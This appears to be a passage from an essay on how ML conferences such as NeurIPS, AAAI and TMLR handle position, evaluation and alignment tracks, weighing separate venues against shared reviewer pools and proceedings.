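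In its first year, the NeurIPS position-paper track replaced the usual replies with a survey of authors and an adjudication process. The organisers found the adjudication noisy but useful for catching misconduct. Authors were frustrated that they couldn't discuss possible changes with reviewers, and NeurIPS restored the discussion for 2026. A single round of replies might be a better compromise than none.

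### What separate venues cost

Good work can reach fewer readers if it is published in a separate venue. Schaeffer and colleagues point to a critique in *Distill*, an online journal, that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Part of that gap exists because a response usually attracts less attention than the original. Still, an author choosing tests for a new DPO variant will probably read recent ICLR and NeurIPS papers before looking at a specialist conference.

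Career credit varies more. Position papers and evaluation-track papers appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, so authors can list them as NeurIPS publications. NeurIPS also lets authors present reproducibility papers at the conference, but those papers stay in TMLR's proceedings. Schaeffer and colleagues say machine-learning researchers much prefer conferences to journals, partly for their visibility and speed. TMLR also publishes the submissions it rejects after review, which could put some people off. In Rao and colleagues' survey, 28% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences that do this, most often because they fear later reviewers will hold the rejection against them.

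AAAI publishes its alignment track in a separate issue of its proceedings. The AAAI (2025) issue has 586 pages, or about 65 papers if each took the nine pages the track now allows. Authors get a recognised conference publication, but they have to choose between this track and the main one before submitting, because AAAI doesn't transfer papers between them.

Specialist reviewers also share assumptions. Reviewers who all work on alignment are more likely to notice a missing test for flattery, but perhaps less likely to question whether such a test measures anything useful. NeurIPS had a similar problem in its 2025 position-paper track, where many people perceived a bias against technical topics. The organisers thought this might be partly because the reviewers' expertise was too narrow. About 35% of the track's reviewers were also unresponsive, and the resulting delays caused some authors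 to miss deadlines for submitting elsewhere.

For 2026, NeurIPS recruited the position track's reviewers from a pool shared with its other tracks and extended the penalties for late reviews to all tracks. The evaluation track already follows the main track's timetable and publishes in the same proceedings. A track with its own criteria but the same readers and a shared pool of reviewers avoids most of the drawbacks of a separate venue. It would improve safety testing more if methods papers also had to meet some of those criteria.
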